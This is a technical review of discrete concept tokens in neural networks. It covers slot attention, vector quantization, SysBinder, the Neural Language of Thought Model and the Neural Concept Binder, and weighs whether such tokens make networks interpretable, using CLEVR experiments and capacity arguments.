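# Discrete Concept Tokens and the Interpretability of Neural Networks: What They Reveal and What They Hide

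## What concept tokens are and why they might make networks readable

A concept token is a discrete code, chosen from a finite list, that a neural network uses to represent something such as a colour or a shape. Engineers build these codes into networks for purposes such as compression and image generation, and also to make the networks easier to understand. People hope to read a series of tokens roughly as they read words, and so learn what the network has detected in a picture and what it will do next.

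Take a picture of a red metal cube beside a blue rubber sphere. An ordinary image network turns the pixels into a long list of real numbers, perhaps several hundred of them: 0.13, −1.42, 0.07 and so on. That list is the network's *representation* of the picture, the internal state from which it computes everything that follows. A network with concept tokens turns the same pixels into something more like this (the codes are invented):

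| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 17 | 4 | 52 |
| Slot 2 | 9 | 31 | 8 |

If someone works out that 17 goes with red things, 9 with blue things, 4 with cubes, 31 with spheres, 52 with metal and 8 with rubber, the table can be read as "red, cube, metal; blue, sphere, rubber".

The list of real numbers is hard to read because no single entry has to stand for anything. Redness may be spread over two hundred entries, each of which also changes when the cube becomes a sphere or moves to the left. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because rotating the whole list and undoing the rotation in the next layer would change the entries but not the network's answers. A heat map of the important pixels doesn't help much either. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a red sports car that a network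 tags as "positive". The heat map highlights the car but doesn't show whether the network responded to a car, to something red or to something sporty.

Researchers can still get information from such a list with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read one property from a representation. How well this works depends on what the network happened to learn. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) fitted linear probes to an ordinary bird-identifying network to read off 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The probes erred 9.3 percent of the time on average, against 3.1 to 3.4 percent for networks trained to predict those attributes.

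Tokens look easier to interpret because they recur. Two pictures will almost never produce exactly the same several hundred real numbers, but code 17 appears in many pictures, and a person can collect them and look for what they share. Because the list of codes is finite, the person could do this for every code. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), which presents a system that learns such codes from unlabelled images, describes continuous representations as easier to learn and more expressive but difficult to interpret, and discrete ones as hard to learn but easier to understand. This is a premise in the paper's introduction, and it needs testing.

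### Codebooks, slots and blocks

The codes come from a *codebook*, a finite list of vectors that the network learns during training. The network computes an ordinary vector *z*, then replaces it with the nearest of the codebook vectors *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ. This replacement is called *vector quantization*, and the chosen vector's number in the list is the token. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) showed how to train a network and its codebook together. Its model compressed colour images of 128 by 128 pixels into 32 by 32 grids of codes from a codebook of 512. This cut the number of bits by a factor of about 43, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

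Those 1,024 codes per picture are discrete, but they don't describe the scene, because each belongs to a small patch of the image and a cube covers many patches. A *slot*, the part of a representation that stands for one object, comes closer. But Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022) point out in *Neural Systematic Binder* that an ordinary slot mixes all of an object's features in one vector, so an object with a new combination of features gets an unfamiliar vector instead of a new arrangement of familiar parts. To fix this, they divided each slot into *blocks*, fixed sections that should each hold one property of the object, but the blocks were still continuous. The Neural Language of Thought Model, introduced by Wu, Lee and Ahn (2024) in *Neural Language of Thought Models*, and the Neural Concept Binder both give each block a discrete code.

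A *property* here is a feature of an object that people can name, such as colour, shape, size or material. A *generating factor* is a variable that determined how the image was made. In synthetic images the two mostly coincide. An exception is the position of the lamp, which is a generating factor, but people wouldn't call it a property of the cube. Nobody has a full list of the generating factors for a photograph.

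A *concept bottleneck model* starts with named concepts. In the version Koh and colleagues studied, people first label the training images with these concepts. One part of the network, *g*, learns to predict the concepts from an image *x*, and another part, *f*, computes the answer from the predicted concepts alone, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Their medical example grades arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact, they can overwrite that one value and see how the grade changes. This is an *intervention*, which means changing one thing while holding the rest fixed to see what follows. Koh and colleagues stress that they intervene on the concept inside the model, not on the knee. Swelling may predict arthritis very well, so correcting the model's prediction of swelling may improve its grade,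 even if causing swelling in a patient would not affect the arthritis. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a paper on synthetic benchmarks for these models, similarly distinguishes between a user who corrects a predicted concept and a user who edits the raw input to change the concept itself.

Bottleneck models need labelled concepts for training. The token systems described above mostly try to do without them, which saves a great deal of annotation but leaves their codes unnamed.

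### The CLEVR scenes

Most of the evidence about concept tokens comes from one family of computer-generated pictures. The original set, *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), tests whether programs can answer questions about images by reasoning. Each of its 100,000 pictures shows three to ten simple objects on a plain ground. The objects are small or large cubes, spheres or cylinders, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours. Just fifteen property values therefore describe 96 kinds of object, which is a large part of the appeal of using one token per property.

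The pictures suit the purpose because the software lists the objects, with their properties and positions, before it renders the image. Anyone can therefore compare a network's tokens with a correct description of the scene. The properties also vary independently, so a token that tracks shape can't be mistaken for one that tracks colour. Johnson and colleagues found that programs that weren't given the picture named the colour correctly about one time in eight and the shape about one time in three, which is no better than guessing.

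Several variants make the test harder:

- CLEVR-CoGenT ties certain colours to certain shapes in training and changes the pairings in the test. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes it as a check on whether models can cope with combinations they have not met.
- CLEVR-Easy lets only shape, colour and position vary.
- CLEVR-Hard adds size and material, and has 137 colours instead of eight.
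- CLEVR-Tex, which derives from the texture-rich benchmark *ClevrTex* (2021), covers objects and background in any of 58 textures.

Wu and colleagues note that the Easy, Hard and Tex versions used in this line of work have larger objects than the originals, so that shape and texture are easier to see. They also concede that their model has been shown to work well only on synthetic scenes, and that its discrete codes are poorly suited to position and pose, which are continuous.

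The name CLEVR refers to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Johnson and colleagues were warning about question-answering programs, but the warning also applies well to tokens. A code can match "red" on every picture anyone has checked and still be tracking something else. Johnson and colleagues add that accuracy on CLEVR is not a goal in itself, since someone could hand-write a program that works only in the CLEVR world.

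### Where the idea comes from

The comparison between internal codes and words is older than neural networks. According to the language of thought hypothesis, thinking takes place in a mental language, often called Mentalese. Its words combine into sentences, and the meaning of each sentence depends on its words and how they fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, William of Ockham gave the first systematic treatment around 1323, and Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* revived the idea in 1975.

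Two of the best-known arguments that thoughts are built from reusable parts concern how concepts combine. The first is that people have a finite stock of concepts but can apparently think an unlimited number of new thoughts. The second is that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as we would expect if both thoughts use the same parts. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used these observations to argue against the neural networks of the day, which had no obvious parts to rearrange. Similarly, in vision, a network that has seen red cubes and blue spheres should be able to handle a blue cube.

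*The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a red dog. One can remove the word "red" from the phrase "a red dog", but not the colour from a picture of a red dog, because the same part of the picture carries both colour and shape. Slots and blocks are an attempt to represent properties such as colour separately, so that they can be removed on their own.

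Wu and colleagues' analogy with language, in which properties are like words, objects like sentences and scenes like paragraphs, has limits. Discrete parts are only one of six typical features of a language of thought that Porot and Mandelbaum list. The others include logical operators such as "not" and "if … then", which a row of colour and shape codes lacks. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) sets a stricter standard. On its account, discrete representations are not enough for the classical hypothesis, which requires strings built from finitely many types of digit and processed much as a digital computer processes them.

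A more practical motive comes from neuro-symbolic AI, the attempt to combine neural perception with symbolic reasoning. Programs that plan or deduce need symbols to work on, and people usually supply them. Lorello and Lippi (2023) argue in *The Challenge of Learning Symbolic Representations* that networks should learn the symbols from perception instead. Following Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, they require a symbol to be arbitrary in form and able to combine with others into larger expressions, and conclude that it must belong to a discrete set. They also ask for other properties, including *non-ambiguity* (different things don't share a symbol) and *purity* (each thing has as few symbols as possible, ideally one).

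Fodor's arguments concern how thoughts combine, and they give no reason to expect that an outsider could read Mentalese. Porot and Mandelbaum compare the language of thought to a computer's machine language, which is thoroughly structured but which hardly anybody reads. Arbitrary tokens also suit a reasoning program better than a human reader, because the program only has to tell 17 from 9, while the reader has to find out that 17 means red and can't tell that from the number itself.

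### The argument from tokens to readability

So readability needs an argument of its own. The papers above supply parts of one, and the following is a reconstruction of how the parts would have to fit together:

1. The network's state passes through discrete tokens.
2. The tokens line up with properties of objects.
3. The names that people give the tokens are right.
4. The tokens carry little information beyond those names.
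5. The network uses the tokens as the names suggest.
6. So a person who reads the tokens can predict and correct the network.

These are separate claims. Each step can hold while the next fails, and step 1 can fail by itself. Yet people start to call a network interpretable when it gets a good score on just one step.

Concept tokens may describe a network's computation without being part of it. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) learns a codebook from the hidden states of a language model whose weights stay frozen. The codes summarise those states, but the model still computes with its original vectors. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) similarly uses a codebook as a passive probe of a network's representations. Such codes may be informative, but overwriting one would not by itself change the network's output. Koh and colleagues make the same point about networks that predict concepts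 as a side task, where editing a predicted concept does not change the answer.

Even if the state does pass through tokens, the tokens may not correspond to anything a person would name, as with the patch codes of van den Oord and colleagues. Tokens that do correspond to a nameable concept may still be given the wrong name. Suppose code 17 consistently marks metal, but the twenty pictures someone inspects all happen to show red metal objects. That person would wrongly label the code "red".

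A correct name can also be incomplete. Suppose the network has two codes for red and tends to use one for cubes and the other for spheres. Both deserve the name "red", but the choice between them also indicates the shape. This is *leakage*, information in a token beyond its name. It is also a failure of purity in Lorello and Lippi's sense. Steps 2 and 4 overlap here, since Marconato and colleagues show formally that leakage amounts to a lack of disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if each part of it responds to at most one generating factor. If step 2 is read strictly enough, step 4 could hardly fail. Still, it seems safer to keep the two steps separate, because researchers often check only how well the learned concepts match the labels, and Marconato and colleagues point out that this measure is insufficient to capture leakage.

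The layers that turn tokens into an answer can also be hard to interpret. Even if "red" means only red, those layers may combine it with "small" and "rubber" in a way nobody would guess. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) argue that either the step from concepts to prediction in a bottleneck model remains a black box, or designers simplify it and lose accuracy.

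The inference in step 6 also assumes that the reader can keep track of the tokens and knows the words for them. A CLEVR scene with ten objects needs forty tokens for colour, shape, size and material alone. Marconato and colleagues mention the term "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. Step 6 could therefore hold for the doctor and fail for the patient, even with the same tokens in the same network.

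## How a network learns one token per property of each object

The Neural Language of Thought Model and the Neural Concept Binder, both from 2024, learn their tokens without labels. They are trained to compress and rebuild pictures, in the hope that codes for things like "red" and "cube" will emerge because they are an efficient way to do this. The models differ mainly in when the codes become discrete. The Neural Language of Thought Model uses codebooks from the first training step, while the Neural Concept Binder trains with continuous vectors and sorts them into codes afterwards.

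### Grouping the picture by object

Both systems build on *slot attention*, a method that Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. An image network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one for each small region, and adds information about where the region is. The slots start as random vectors. Then a loop runs, three times in the model of Wu and colleagues:

1. The network computes a similarity score for every pair of slot and feature vector.
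2. For each feature vector, it turns the scores into shares that add up to one across the slots. If slot 1 gets 0.9 of a feature, only 0.1 is left for the other slots.
3. For each slot, it averages the feature vectors, weighted by that slot's shares.
4. A small recurrent network updates the slot with this average.

Step 2 separates the objects. A slot that happens to resemble the cube's features gets most of them, resembles them more closely after the update, and gets even more of them in the next round. In ordinary attention, the shares add up to one across the inputs rather than across the slots, so every slot could end up representing the same cube. Because the starting vectors are random, the cube may land in slot 1 on one run and in slot 3 on the next. A slot's number therefore doesn't identify the object in it, but the blocks inside each slot keep a fixed order.

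### From slots to tokens

SysBinder, the mechanism with which Singh and colleagues divide each slot into equal blocks, changes step 4. Each block has its own small recurrent network and receives only its own segment of the average. SysBinder then compares the updated block *b* with a list of learned vectors, the *prototypes*, and replaces it with a weighted mixture of them:

*b* → softmax(*b* · *C*ᵀ / √*d*) · *C*

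Here the rows of *C* are the prototypes and *d* is the length of a block. A block might be 70 percent one prototype and 30 percent another, so SysBinder's blocks remain continuous.

The Neural Language of Thought Model replaces the mixture with a choice. (Wu, Lee and Ahn, in *Object-Centric Semantic Vector Quantization*, had already described this part of the design at a workshop in 2023.) Block *m* of slot *n*, written *b*ₙₘ, becomes the nearest vector in codebook *m*, whose number *k* is the token:

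*b*ₙₘ → *e*ₘₖ, where *k* = argminⱼ ‖*b*ₙₘ − *e*ₘⱼ‖

Each block position has one codebook, which all objects share. The codes for block 3 of the cube and block 3 of the sphere come from the same list, which makes block 3 more likely to hold the same kind of information for every object.

Finally, a decoder rebuilds the picture from the chosen vectors. The decoder is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It predicts a grid of patch codes one at a time, and another network turns these codes into pixels. The patch codes are like those of van den Oord and colleagues, but this model uses them only to produce the output picture.

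For CLEVR-Easy, Wu and colleagues used four slots, eight blocks per slot and 64 codes per block, which makes 32 tokens per picture. Because there are eight blocks for only three properties (shape, colour and position), "one token per property" describes the aim better than the result. On CLEVR-Hard, there is also no single block that can give each of the 137 colours its own code, because each codebook still has only 64 entries.

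Nothing in this design specifies colour or shape. CLEVR-Easy has eight colours and three shapes, and all 24 combinations would fit into one codebook of 64, so the small codebooks don't force the network to encode colour and shape separately. The separate networks and shared codebooks make it more likely that each property gets its own token, but they don't guarantee it.

Guaranteeing that the blocks can be recovered requires extra assumptions. *LinSlot* (Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a related continuous design. It takes the slots as given and assumes, among other things, that each slot is a sum of contributions from its properties. The blocks can then be recovered except for their order and a constant shift. One of the conditions is that no property has exactly as many values as there are combinations of two other properties' values, presumably because a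 property with 24 values would otherwise look just like a pair with eight and three.

### Training through a choice

The training procedure calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's numbers would change the error, which is called the gradient, and then adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. This doesn't work when the network chooses the nearest code. A tiny change in a block almost always leaves the same code nearest, so the error doesn't change and the gradient is zero.

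The usual remedy is the *straight-through* gradient. On the way forward, the network uses the chosen code. On the way back, the procedure copies the gradient from the code onto the original block, as if the replacement had never happened. This is an approximation, and it works best when the block and its code are close together. The standard training loss for such models, which Wu and colleagues start from, includes terms to keep them close:

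*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + ‖sg[*b*] − *e*‖² + β‖*b* − sg[*e*]‖²

The first term is the difference between the picture *x* and its reconstruction *x̂*. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the bracketed quantity as a constant. The second term therefore moves the code *e* towards the block, and the third, called the commitment loss, moves the block towards the code. The weight β, which was 50 in these experiments, sets the strength of the commitment loss. The Neural Language of Thought Model replaces the second term with a running average, which trained faster. It moves each code towards the blocks recently assigned to it.

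Another problem is that unused codes get no updates, so they stay far from the data and remain unused. In the worst case, nearly all blocks are assigned to a handful of codes. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues count how often each code is used. When the count falls below a threshold, they move the code next to a randomly picked block from the current batch of pictures, where it may be the nearest code and get used again.

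### Why not one code per object?

Using blocks requires fewer codes than giving each whole object a single code, though single codes would be simpler. With five colours and five shapes, a codebook of whole objects needs 5 × 5 = 25 entries, one for each combination, while separate codebooks for colour and shape need only 5 + 5 = 10 in total. The gap widens with each further property, and adding position widens it much more.

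Wu and colleagues tried it anyway by setting the number of blocks to one. On CLEVR-Easy, the slots no longer separated the objects cleanly and the model couldn't rebuild the picture. On 2D Sprites, a simpler set of flat coloured shapes, one slot took in all the foreground objects. The number of codes doesn't fully explain this, since the model still failed when the experimenters adjusted the size of the codebook. Another likely reason is that the quantization happens inside the slot-attention loop, so if the available codes describe an object badly, the next round of grouping starts from a bad description.

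They also varied the number of blocks on 2D Sprites scenes with three objects. To score each choice, they trained a second transformer on the tokens, the way a language model is trained on words, and had it generate new scenes. They counted a scene as correct if it followed the dataset's rule that exactly one object has a property no other object shares.

| Blocks per slot | Correct generated scenes |
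|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 75.8% |
| 8 | 75.0% |
| 16 | 55.5% |
| 32 | 54.7% |

The scores come from inspecting 128 pictures by hand for each model, so the results for four and eight blocks differ by a single picture. The collapse at one and two blocks is clear evidence that the model needs to divide its slots. The decline after eight is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues suspect that it happened because more blocks mean longer sequences for the second transformer, whose size stayed the same, so the tokens themselves may have been just as good.

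Training also did not converge well with fewer than 32 codes per block, and the reconstructions came out black. Position can use any number of codes, but 2D Sprites has only twelve shapes and seven colours, so a shape or colour block in a working model will have many more codes than values to represent. The choice between codes with the same name could then leak other information.

### Sorting the blocks afterwards

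The Neural Concept Binder avoids the problem of training through a choice. Its first stage is simply SysBinder, with its continuous mixtures, trained to rebuild pictures. Only when that is finished does the second stage produce codes:

1. Run the trained encoder on a set of pictures and collect all the vectors that appear in block 1, then all those in block 2, and so on.
2. Within each block, group similar vectors with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions and does not need to know the number of clusters in advance.
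3. For each cluster, store its average and a few typical members, together with an arbitrary number for the cluster.
4. For a new picture, find the stored vector nearest to each block and output the number of its cluster.

That number is the token. SysBinder describes an object with 2,048 real numbers in this setup, and the Neural Concept Binder reduces them to at most sixteen tokens. In the experiments, the clustering used pictures with one object each, so that people could inspect the clusters more easily. The system treated the slot with the highest attention value as the object, and this choice matched the true outlines in 99.45 percent of 2,000 pictures.

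The number of clusters isn't fixed in advance, so it depends on what the block contains. According to *Neural Concept Binder*, most blocks had at most about 20 clusters on CLEVR-Easy and 50 on CLEVR, which is more than any property in those datasets needs. One colour, such as grey, may have several clusters. A few blocks had far more clusters, either because they contained nothing useful or because they encoded position, which has no natural clusters.

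A drawback of this order of training is that the tokens don't affect what the encoder learns, because the decoder rebuilds the picture from the continuous vectors and never receives the tokens. They become part of a computation only when someone builds another program that uses them. In the Neural Language of Thought Model, by contrast, everything the decoder receives has passed through the codebooks.

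### Why discrete codes from the start can fail

*Neural Concept Binder* provides the best evidence that the order matters, in an experiment that trained SysBinder itself with hard codes. SysBinder's softmax has a *temperature*, a number that controls how evenly it mixes the prototypes. At a temperature of 0.0001, practically all the weight goes to one prototype, which effectively makes the code hard.

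With this setting from the start, SysBinder learned nothing. Classifiers that tried to read the objects' properties from its codes got 22.92 percent right on CLEVR-Easy, with no variation between runs. Guessing would give the same score, because the average of one in eight for colour and one in three for shape is 22.92 percent. On CLEVR, the classifiers got 36.46 percent right, which also matches guessing to two decimal places.

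The probable reason is the zero gradient described above. At such a low temperature, a small change in a block doesn't change the weights, and this version of SysBinder has no straight-through gradient to compensate. Another problem is that the blocks are close to random early in training, so they fall on arbitrary codes, and the decoder starts to rely on those codes before the blocks mean anything.

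Halving the temperature every 50 passes through the data worked much better on average, but the results on CLEVR varied widely between runs. *Neural Concept Binder* takes this as a sign that some runs get stuck in poor solutions.

Something similar happened with photographs. Martinez Pozos and Meza Ruiz (2025), in *Extracting Symbolic Sequences from Visual Representations via Self-Supervised Learning*, trained a network to describe small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection with short strings of symbols, and compared three ways of making the symbols discrete. With a low-temperature softmax and a vocabulary of 256 symbols, a classifier using the strings chose the correct category out of ten 9.95 percent of the time, which is again chance. Its accuracy was 29 percent with 128 symbols and 33 percent with 512. Vector quantization gave between 21 and 34 percent. The best method, which adds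 random noise to the choice of symbol during training and gradually lowers the temperature, reached 53 percent, compared with 93 percent for the continuous features from which the symbols came.

The Neural Language of Thought Model shows that training with discrete codes from the beginning can work with the straight-through gradient, the commitment loss and the restarts. However, *Neural Concept Binder* reports that this model's tokens retained less information about object properties than the Neural Concept Binder's. The comparison may favor the Neural Concept Binder because the same paper introduced it, but the gap was large.

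Training in stages seems to help even when nothing is discrete. Gandhi and colleagues trained their slots alone before adding the blocks. When they trained everything together, their disentanglement score fell from 0.97 to 0.85 out of 1. One of the four training variants they tried collapsed completely.

### Later systems and real pictures

Three other projects continue parts of this work. In *Discrete JEPA*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2025) look for a better training task than rebuilding pixels. *Slot-MLLM* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a large language model slot-based tokens so that it can both generate photographs and answer questions about them. *TrackTok* (Pham, Wewer and colleagues, 2026) uses object-based tokens to compress video. The table shows which parts of the 2024 designs each system has.

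| | Discrete codes | Separate objects | Separate properties | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2D Sprites, CLEVR variants, rendered scans of household objects |
| *Neural Concept Binder* | Yes, after training | Yes | Yes | CLEVR variants |
| Baek and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Synthetic sequences of sprites and balls |
| Martinez Pozos and Meza Ruiz | Yes | No | No | Small photographs |
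| Chi and colleagues | Yes, after training | Yes, roughly | No | Photographs |
| Gandhi and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | CLEVR variants |
| Pham and colleagues | No | Yes, roughly | No | Real video |

None of these systems produces one discrete code per property of each object on real photographs or video. Wu and colleagues' closest attempt used generated scenes containing 3D scans of real shoes, bottles, cans and cups. Their standard model smoothed out the objects, and a larger one did noticeably better.

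Separating objects in photographs is the part that has advanced most. Slot attention that learns by rebuilding pixels can struggle with complex real images, and *FORLA* (2025) notes that recent work on such images all relies on large pretrained vision models. The slots then learn to rebuild the pretrained model's features instead of the pixels, a change *QASA* (2026) credits to a system called DINOSAUR. DINOv2, a common choice of pretrained model, learns from images without labels. Its features already follow object boundaries well, according to *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025), so slot attention can separate the objects more easily.

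Chi and colleagues also build on DINOv2, and train with 70 million pairs of images and texts. Like the Neural Concept Binder, their system first learns continuous slots and then makes them discrete. Each of the 32 slots gets four codes from one shared codebook of 8,192. The first code approximates the slot, and each later code approximates the error that remains. Four codes allow about 4.5 quadrillion descriptions of an object, which avoids the counting problem without blocks. But because the second code is a correction to the first, there's no reason for it to stand for colour or any other property.

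Even the match between slots and objects is only approximate. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the slots scored 0.20 for matching the true outlines of things in photographs, compared with 0.14 without slot attention. Chi and colleagues call these scores modest and use them only as a diagnostic. Doubling the number of slots to 64 improved the reconstructions but lowered the match with objects to 0.11, apparently because the slots began to split objects into pieces. When the language model answers questions about an image, it receives the continuous slots, because the discrete codes lose detail. With discrete codes as input, its score on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 57.3 to 54.5.

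The video system does not use discrete codes. Pham and colleagues cluster the features of a pretrained video model and start each token from one of the clusters, so a token tends to follow the same object as it moves. With 128 tokens, their system generated video about as well as an earlier one did with 1,024. They argue that a fixed codebook limits compression because a model can choose different codes for each video but cannot change the codes themselves. This gives people who mainly want compression a reason to give up discrete codes, which were supposed to make tokens readable.

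Baek and colleagues found a reason to keep tokens discrete. Their network hides part of a picture and predicts an internal representation of the missing part, so the tokens need not store every visual detail. A set of tokens from one shared codebook summarises the whole picture, without slots or blocks. The researchers tested whether the network could continue a sequence of images according to a pattern. For a single sprite that changes colour, the discrete version still predicted every colour correctly after 200 steps, while the continuous versions got worse as small errors accumulated. At first, though, the discrete version predicted position less accurately than one of the continuous versions. The sprites and balls are simpler than CLEVR scenes, so this result doesn't bring discrete tokens closer to working on photographs.

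Separating properties has progressed least. In October 2026, Gandhi and colleagues still tested it on CLEVR-Easy, CLEVR-Hard and CLEVR-Tex. They also found a hint that slots for more realistic objects have some of the necessary structure. If colour contributes separately to a slot, turning a red object blue should shift the slot in the same direction whatever the object is. They measured how similar these shifts were for pairs of different objects, where 1 means the same direction. On CLEVR-Easy, the similarity was 0.66 with standard slot attention, compared with 0.22 for shifts from different properties. On MOVi-C, a synthetic set with more realistic objects, the figures were only 0.22 and 0.10. They attribute the low values to slots that split or merged objects.

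Some properties of a picture, such as lighting and artistic style, don't belong to any one object, and nothing in slot attention encourages the network to put them in a slot of their own. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) tested two slot-based systems. Both separated the objects reasonably well but identified the picture's style only about 10 percent of the time.

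## What making a representation discrete changes

The argument for readable tokens begins with the claim that a network's state passes through discrete codes. Every state stored on a computer is literally discrete, because computers store each number in a finite number of bits. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so a list of such numbers also has a finite, though usually enormous, number of possible values.

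It is more useful to call a representation discrete if the network picks entries from a fixed list short enough for a person to go through, passes them on unchanged, and passes on nothing else about the input at that point. A simple test is whether every later layer receives exactly the same thing for any two inputs with the same codes. The Neural Language of Thought Model meets this standard, because its decoder receives the same input for any two pictures with the same 32 codes. The Neural Concept Binder meets it only when another program uses its tokens, since its own decoder uses the continuous blocks.

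### Tokens, neurons and features

In recent work on language models, a *neuron* is one unit in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, one of the model's repeated components. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron's output as a single number. The model multiplies this number by the neuron's own vector and adds the result to its running internal state (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The neuron's vector is fixed, like a token's codebook entry, but the amount of it that the model adds varies continuously.

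A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that re-expresses the first one's internal state as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. Each vector and its activation make up a *feature*. The blogger nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, gives the activation formula for a close relative, the transcoder:

*a* = max(0, *x* · *e* + *c*)

Here *x* is the model's state, and *e* and *c* are learned. The result is zero or a positive number. In nuppal's transcoders for the small language model GPT-2, about 10 to 20 features are active for each piece of text. People often list the active features like words, which makes them look like tokens, but the list omits how strongly each one is active.

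| | What the network passes on | What depends on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Concept token | *e*ₖ | Which entry *k* it picks |
| Neuron | *a* · *w* | The number *a*, positive or negative |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | *a* · *w*, usually with *a* = 0 | The number *a*, zero or positive |
| Weighted mixture of codes | *π*₁*e*₁ + … + *π*ₖ*e*ₖ | The weights *π*, which add up to one |

The same vector can have different effects at different strengths, so a reader who ignores the strengths may lose much more than how red something is or how certainly it is red. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that changed a language model's behaviour when he added it to the model's internal state. At four different strengths, the vector steered the model towards four different tasks, one of which was to write in a negative tone. In a second experiment,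 two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third one.

The experiments show that later layers can respond to different strengths of a vector as if they were different signals. They don't show that networks normally use strengths this way, because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects. The second result also suggests that adding half of one code to half of another may not produce a meaning between the two.

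### A language model that mixes its codes

The hardest case for the definition is a language model from September 2026 with 8.9 billion parameters. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) describes it as predicting discrete concepts that each span several pieces of text. The model has codebooks and matches vectors to their nearest entries, but whether its concepts are discrete depends on what it does after the matching.

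The model averages its internal states over every four text tokens, then splits the resulting vector of 4,096 numbers into 32 segments of 128 numbers. Each segment has a codebook of 128 entries. During training, the entry nearest to each segment moves towards it, as in ordinary vector quantization. To predict the next concept, a separate module takes the unquantized averages for the text so far and produces 128 weights for each segment. The model then passes on the weighted average of all 128 entries for each segment, never the nearest entry alone. The target it learns to predict is also the unquantized average.

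The representation isn't discrete, even though the codebook is finite. Unless the 128 entries happen to be affinely dependent, their weighted averages fill a 127-dimensional region of a 128-dimensional space, so a mixture can vary in almost as many independent ways as the original segment. The team's reasons for using mixtures have little to do with readability. Mixtures avoid the zero gradient that comes with a hard choice, and because they must stay inside that region, the predictions can't drift to arbitrary vectors.

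A mixture is closer to discrete when more of its weight falls on one entry. If nearly all the weight in each segment fell on one entry, naming that entry would lose little, but if the top two entries had weights of 0.4 and 0.35, naming only the first would leave out 60% of the mixture. In this model, however, other connections also carry continuous states from the concept module to the layers that predict the text, so the codes would be an incomplete record of what the module passes on even if it selected a single code for each segment.

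### How much the tokens can carry

Discreteness by itself limits how much information a representation can carry. With *M* blocks and *K* codes per block, an object's tokens can carry at most *M* · log₂*K* bits. For CLEVR-Easy, the Neural Language of Thought Model uses eight blocks with 64 codes each, so the limit is 8 × 6 = 48 bits per object. Before quantization, the object's slot has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits each.

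This is a large reduction, but 48 bits is still far more than the named properties need. The 24 combinations of shape and colour in CLEVR-Easy take log₂24 ≈ 4.6 bits. Position takes some of the rest, and 14 bits are enough to locate an object's centre to the nearest pixel in a 128 by 128 picture. Apparent size adds little, because in these scenes an object looks bigger mainly when it is closer.

| | Bits per object |
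|---|---|
| Limit for eight blocks of 64 codes | 48 |
| Shape and colour | 4.6 |
| Position to the nearest pixel | 14 |
| Left over | 29.4 |

The leftover bits allow about 700 million different sets of tokens for, say, a red cube at a particular pixel. Differences among these sets could encode the cube's orientation, its lighting, the objects next to it, or a property no one has named.

That is an upper limit, and the network may use much less. Two blocks may repeat the same information, and a colour block that used only eight of its codes would carry at most three bits. Restarting rarely used codes during training counteracts such underuse. Leakage occurs if the spare capacity carries information beyond the tokens' names.

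Wu and colleagues could not train their model on 2D Sprites with codebooks small enough to match the properties, such as eight codes for eight colours. Using four blocks instead of eight was a better way to reduce capacity. It halves the limit to 24 bits, but shape and colour in that dataset need only 6.4. On CLEVR-Hard, the model has sixteen blocks and a limit of 96 bits, while shape, colour and material together need less than 10.

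### Token numbers and the vectors behind them

The next program can receive a token as a number, such as 17, or as the corresponding codebook vector, *e*₁₇. Anyone who has the codebook can convert one into the other, so both contain the same information. Yet Wu and colleagues found that what a second network could learn depended heavily on which form it received.

Their first test was an odd-one-out puzzle with 2D Sprites. Each picture has one object in each quadrant, and one of the four has a shape or colour that none of the others share. The researchers first trained the image models on all twelve shapes and seven colours. They then froze these models and trained a second network to pick the odd quadrant from their representations, using only nine of the shapes and four of the colours. They tested this network on the remaining three shapes and three colours, where guessing would be right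 25 percent of the time.

The second test used CLEVR-Hard. Every shape, colour and material has a number, and the network must add up the highest material, colour and shape numbers in the picture. If these are 1, 5 and 6, the answer is 12. In this test, the second network's training data included every property value, but 50 test objects combined those values in new ways.

| Input to the second network | Odd-one-out, unseen shapes and colours | CLEVR-Hard, familiar objects | CLEVR-Hard, new combinations |
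|---|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 46.8% | 68.2% | 64.5% |
| Codebook vectors | 99.1% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| Continuous SysBinder blocks | 67.6% | 79.6% | 70.1% |

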